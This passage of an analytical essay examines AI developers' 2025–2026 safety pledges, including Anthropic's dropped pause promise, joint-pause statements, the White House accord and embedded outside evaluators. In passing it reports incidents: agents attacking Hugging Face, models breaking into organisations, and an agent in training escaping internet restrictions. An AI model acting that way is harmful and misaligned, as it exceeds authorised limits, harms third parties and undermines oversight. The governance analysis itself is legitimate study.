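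This is probably the most convincing of the premises, but it doesn't by itself favour version 3.0. Anthropic could have kept the consequence and let an outside body decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Under version 3.0 the company still makes that decision, and may still have to delay if it decides that a model has crossed, so some of the bad incentive remains.

Anthropic adds that it might be impossible to meet the highest standards alone. It cites a RAND report which found that the strictest level of security, meant to stop the most capable states, is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from government. But the 2023 promise was written for this situation, since it committed the company to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. If the safeguards are impossible, that is a reason to drop the promise only if pausing alone does more harm than good. Most of the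 argument therefore depends on this second premise.

### Whether it was ever a pledge

Karnofsky says that a long voluntary pause was never one of the main goals. He and others wanted such policies to push companies to work harder on safeguards, give lawmakers something to copy, and build agreement about the risks, none of which required an unbreakable promise. He thinks a rigid promise can force a company into burdensome steps that do little for safety, which can turn people against safety measures in general. He wishes the original policy had given less of an impression that Anthropic would pause unilaterally, though he thinks a unilateral pause might be right in some future situation.

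Critics reply that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can rewrite the commitment whenever it would have to pause. Some say Anthropic's employees repeatedly assured them that the policy would bind the company, and that people chose jobs partly because of it. If the promise had always depended on other companies, Anthropic could have written that in 2023. Karnofsky has answered that he has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom.

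The 2023 text partly supports both sides. Anthropic reserved the right to amend the policy, and it followed its stated procedure by publishing the new version. But it also told readers to expect mostly incremental changes, and a big loosening only in an extreme emergency. Most readers would not have taken that to mean competition from other American companies.

Williams and Freund, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, at first disliked the update but came to see it more favourably. They think Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, but would then have fallen behind. It could also have kept the promise and used the escape clause, but that would have tempted it to play down how much risk its own models added. They prefer the third option, which was to drop the promise openly and offer more information. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they point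 out that the company didn't lower any existing safeguards.

They still think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks, because publishing a report that admits the risk won't cause the kind of scandal that breaking a pause pledge would have. They also think the company could have promised more on its own without falling behind. For example, it could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before it releases a model above a certain capability. They argue that if the real problem is that companies can't act alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

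Their preference for honesty is reasonable if the promise was already empty, but Anthropic credits the policy with the safeguards on Opus 4, which suggests that it wasn't. A promise that a company will probably break in the extreme case can still influence it in cases where the promise is easier to keep, because managers don't know in advance which case they will face. If the Roadmap puts as much pressure on staff as the old policy did, little of this influence is lost. Karnofsky hopes it will but says he can't be sure.

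### The same escape at other companies

By the time Anthropic published version 3.0, its three largest American rivals had all made some of their safeguards depend on other developers.

| Company | Date of the framework | How its promises depend on others |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | February 2025 | It stops developing a model over a catastrophic risk only if the model would "uniquely" enable the harm |
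| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Whether it adopts the safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |

OpenAI attached the clearest conditions. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Outsiders can at least check for the announcement. Meta's clause takes effect without an announcement, because a harm that Meta's model enables may stop being unique when a rival releases its own model.

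Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their promises, but it can't have prompted these three clauses, which are about a year older. Anthropic's own escape clause of October 2024 came before all three and could have served as an example, but it is at least as likely that all four companies were responding to the same competition.

These clauses differ from a conditional pledge, in which two companies each promise to be careful if the other is. Each then has a reason to keep its promise, because breaking it would free the other. Under the clauses above, any developer can free the rest, including one that never promised anything, and each company decides for itself whether this has happened. For example, if safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10 and one developer released a dangerous model with safeguards worth 4, OpenAI could lower its own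 from 8 to 5 and still comply with its framework. The more developers there are, the more likely one of them is to set off such a reaction.

By summer 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's index, all four companies had weakened or voided their promises to pause, despite their commitments in Seoul. But Anthropic and OpenAI paused parts of their training later that year.

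## The 2026 calls for AI developers to slow down together

While the largest American AI developers were weakening their individual promises to pause, they began to say they might slow down together. Between June and September 2026, several of them endorsed the idea of a joint pause, many of their employees asked the US government to help prepare for one, and six companies signed an accord at the White House. None of the companies promised to slow down. Anthropic individually made the most concrete promise, which was to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would match it.

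### What the companies agreed to

By June, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed having the option to slow or pause work on the most advanced models, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause too. The Future of Life Institute notes that all these statements came with heavy conditions. Well-resourced developers in several countries, including the US and China, would have to stop at the same time, on the same verifiable terms.

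On 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the signers included chief executives and chief scientists. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to control the pace of automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that they wanted these tools in case a slowdown became necessary.

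OpenAI also endorsed the letter as a company, in a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI said that "at some point in the future" AI development may accelerate so much that the world needs to pace it. It hoped to contribute to US government-led work, shared with other developers, on the tools needed to do so, but it could contribute without ever delaying a model.

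Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on 12 September in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". The news agency ANI reported that he proposed placing evaluators inside the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match that commitment. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that he promised to give evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems.

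On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions. They also promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The accord is voluntary. Associated Press reported that President Trump would name someone to oversee it, but each company hires its own auditor.

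| Statement | What the companies offered | Kind of pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsements of a pause (by June) | To support a pause if rivals in several countries stop too | Conditional and jointly monitored in outline, but with no text to sign |
| OpenAI's endorsement of "Pacing the Frontier" (July) | To help develop tools for a slowdown | Barely a pledge |
| Amodei's essay (12 September) | To embed outside evaluators | Individual |
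| Altman's answer (12 September) | To do the same | Matched |
| White House accord (29 September) | To monitor models and work with an outside auditor | Collective and parallel |

A matched pledge is an individual pledge that copies one a rival has just made. Unlike a conditional pledge, it still binds the second company if the first breaks its word. Altman, for example, didn't say OpenAI would admit evaluators only if Anthropic did.

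### An offer that nobody can accept

The Future of Life Institute objects that no company has committed to moving first. It adds that the proposals don't define what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would judge disputes.

The missing definitions are the bigger problem. Under a conditional pledge nobody would have to stop first, but the text has to be specific enough for a rival to accept. For example, Anthropic could write: "Once OpenAI and Google DeepMind have signed this text, none of us will train a model above a stated amount of computing power for six months. One auditor will check all of us, and we are all free to resume if the auditor reports a breach." OpenAI would have to sign or refuse, and the public would learn something either way. A rival can't accept or refuse a statement like "we support the option to pause", and a company that makes it can always maintain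 that the conditions for pausing haven't arrived.

The companies have a partial answer, since nobody can yet verify a joint pause and the purpose of the July letter was to get the tools for that built. That is a sensible place to start, but it doesn't explain why they didn't specify what would trigger a pause or how long it would last, which needs no new technology. Competition law, which made the soy traders' moratorium vulnerable, gives them a better reason for caution. American rivals might want the government's protection before agreeing to limit their output.

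That protection may be slow to come. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Trump praised the executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and signalled that he would leave the companies alone. The US and China agreed in September to hold talks on advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November, but talks are far short of an agreement on identical limits.

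Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which assurances alone wouldn't help. The companies say they would slow down if their rivals did, but a company that intended to race would have reason to say the same. A specific offer would be better evidence of what they want, because a company that intended to race would risk having its offer accepted.

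### What Anthropic did about its evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI made roughly the same promise to embed evaluators, so we can test whether they matched each other by comparing the terms they went on to grant. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators have access comparable to an employee's. They can observe a model during training, question staff, and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

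Anthropic announced this first partnership, with the consultancy Accenture, six days after Amodei's essay. Accenture wasn't the most independent choice. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group and that Anthropic would pay for the evaluation directly. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess.

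The next evaluator was METR, the non-profit that keeps the list of safety frameworks. On 15 October, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture remained off limits. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

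SecureBio, a non-profit that reviews Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks, has narrower access and needs approval to publish. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

On 5 November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a reasonable aim for a company worried about racing, but it also protects the company's lead. Readers have to trust METR's judgement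 on much of the evidence, though METR was allowed to tell them this.

Anthropic had worked with METR on several reviews of its Risk Reports over the previous year, so it might have widened METR's access somewhat even without Amodei's pledge. Still, METR arrived 33 days after the pledge, and Anthropic did roughly what it had promised on the main terms.

### How far OpenAI matched it

OpenAI had also given outsiders access before anyone made a pledge. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it invited two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit to investigate. They initially got two days on site, and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to review that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

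In October, while negotiating with new evaluators, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said publicly that they thought they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC reported their account and OpenAI's response, which disputed it and said the company was finalising contracts with assessors. Whoever is right, employees who read about the dismissals may be less willing to talk to an evaluator.

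On 16 November, 65 days after Altman's promise, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. All four study AI safety, but each has a limited task. Apollo will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce will check the quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

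| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | About the same as the company's risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Limits on publication | Narrow redactions, no veto over findings | Redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Redactions of non-public information, no results on internal-only models |
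| May explain how the limits affected its work | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The agreements at OpenAI are also short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working there for four months, and Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

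OpenAI hasn't yet matched Anthropic's pledge. The best evidence comes from Transluce, one of OpenAI's assessors. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". The three dismissed researchers also think OpenAI has retreated from Altman's promise, but they have reasons to be angry with the company, while Transluce had just agreed to work with it.

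OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. That expectation is more believable because OpenAI has already agreed with Transluce on a broader assessment in early 2027. Some of the current terms are also decent: Transluce accepts no payment, will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused, and will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If the 2027 assessment includes employee-like access, OpenAI will have kept its promise, but late.

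Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the programme but notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is a serious gap for the study of pledges, because such a check could have settled whether OpenAI assigned the risk tiers missing from its system cards.

### Whether matching made the difference

OpenAI would probably have admitted some outsiders without Anthropic's example, since it did so in July. Its announcement also linked the assessments to the White House accord and, as Mowshowitz points out, didn't mention Altman's pledge. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* concludes that political pressure forced OpenAI to act, but Altman made his promise more than two weeks before the accord. California's lawsuit can't have prompted the programme either, because the state sued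 on the day of the announcement and OpenAI had been finalising contracts since October. The state's investigation, which began in September, may have added some pressure.

Comparing OpenAI with the accord's other four signers could help separate these explanations. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI have promised to work with an outside auditor, but unlike Altman, they weren't responding to a rival's promise of employee-like access. If they give auditors about as much access as OpenAI does, the accord alone could explain OpenAI's programme. If they give much less, Anthropic's example or the July attack probably mattered. OpenAI's correspondence with evaluators would be more direct evidence, especially if it showed that OpenAI had offered similar terms before 12 September.

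The details of access also matter for any future slowdown, because an auditor can't confirm that a company has stopped training large models without seeing how it uses all of its computers. METR's assessment of one selected training run at OpenAI can't reveal a second run somewhere else. METR might be able to see enough at Anthropic, but the company considers information about computing power commercially sensitive. A joint agreement could solve this by letting the auditor publish only whether each company stayed below the agreed limit.

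### What the companies paused on their own

Meanwhile, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work without waiting for others. The table draws on OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and reports by Reuters, Anadolu Agency and the Press Trust of India.

| Decision in 2026 | What preceded it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August | Its agents attacked Hugging Face in July |
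| OpenAI paused internal work on GPT-6 Astra that didn't meet stricter controls (announced 7 August) | It couldn't rule out that the model had reached its "critical" level of danger |
| Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused riskier training environments for several weeks (announced 31 August) | Its models had broken into three organisations during faulty tests |
| OpenAI paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models (by 25 September) | An agent in training got past internet restrictions on 20 September |
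| OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (reported 28 September) | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests |

The August restriction on Astra is the action best explained by a prior pledge, because "critical" is the highest level in the safety framework OpenAI had already published. Even in that case, the attack on Hugging Face a few weeks earlier had given OpenAI another reason to be careful with a model that was good at hacking. Internal messages would show whether managers discussed what the framework required or mainly the recent attack.

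Incidents explain the other training pauses better than pledges do. Altman said the attack on Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause, and called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios. No earlier joint statement required a pause. Anthropic's decision doesn't fit its remaining promises to delay either, which depend on how advanced and how safe its competitors are.

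The effect of the incidents is harder to separate from the effect of the publicity they caused. Hugging Face had disclosed the July attack before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, so OpenAI was dealing with a breach the public already knew about. For Anthropic, knowing when the halt began would help. If it began before Anthropic disclosed the break-ins on 30 July, public criticism of them can't have been the reason. In September, OpenAI attributed its pause to the agent that had got past the restrictions, but Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. If OpenAI stopped most of the work before it told anyone outside the company, concern about the models is the more likely motive.

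OpenAI appears to have shelved the release because of the test results, but outside pressure may have changed how it responded to them. OpenAI could clarify this by publishing how often GPT-6.1 Astra and the models before it exceeded their limits in the same tests. If OpenAI had released an earlier model that did just as badly, the investigations and bad press of September would explain the decision better than the results do.

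These decisions also give some evidence on the claim that stopping alone would do a company too much harm. OpenAI restarted its delayed run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so a few weeks' pause evidently didn't ruin it, though we can't tell from this what a year-long pause would do. OpenAI also had its own reasons to pause. A developer whose agents break into other companies can face lawsuits and lose customers, so it gains by fixing the problem whatever its rivals do. Members of Responsible Care may have prevented accidents for a similar reason.

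Altman has said that society may need time to "harden" against new AI capabilities. A developer that slowed down to give society that time would bear most of the burden itself, while its rivals and everyone else shared the benefit. If one company paused after a rival's incident, or before anything had gone wrong, that would therefore be much stronger evidence that the companies mean their joint statements.
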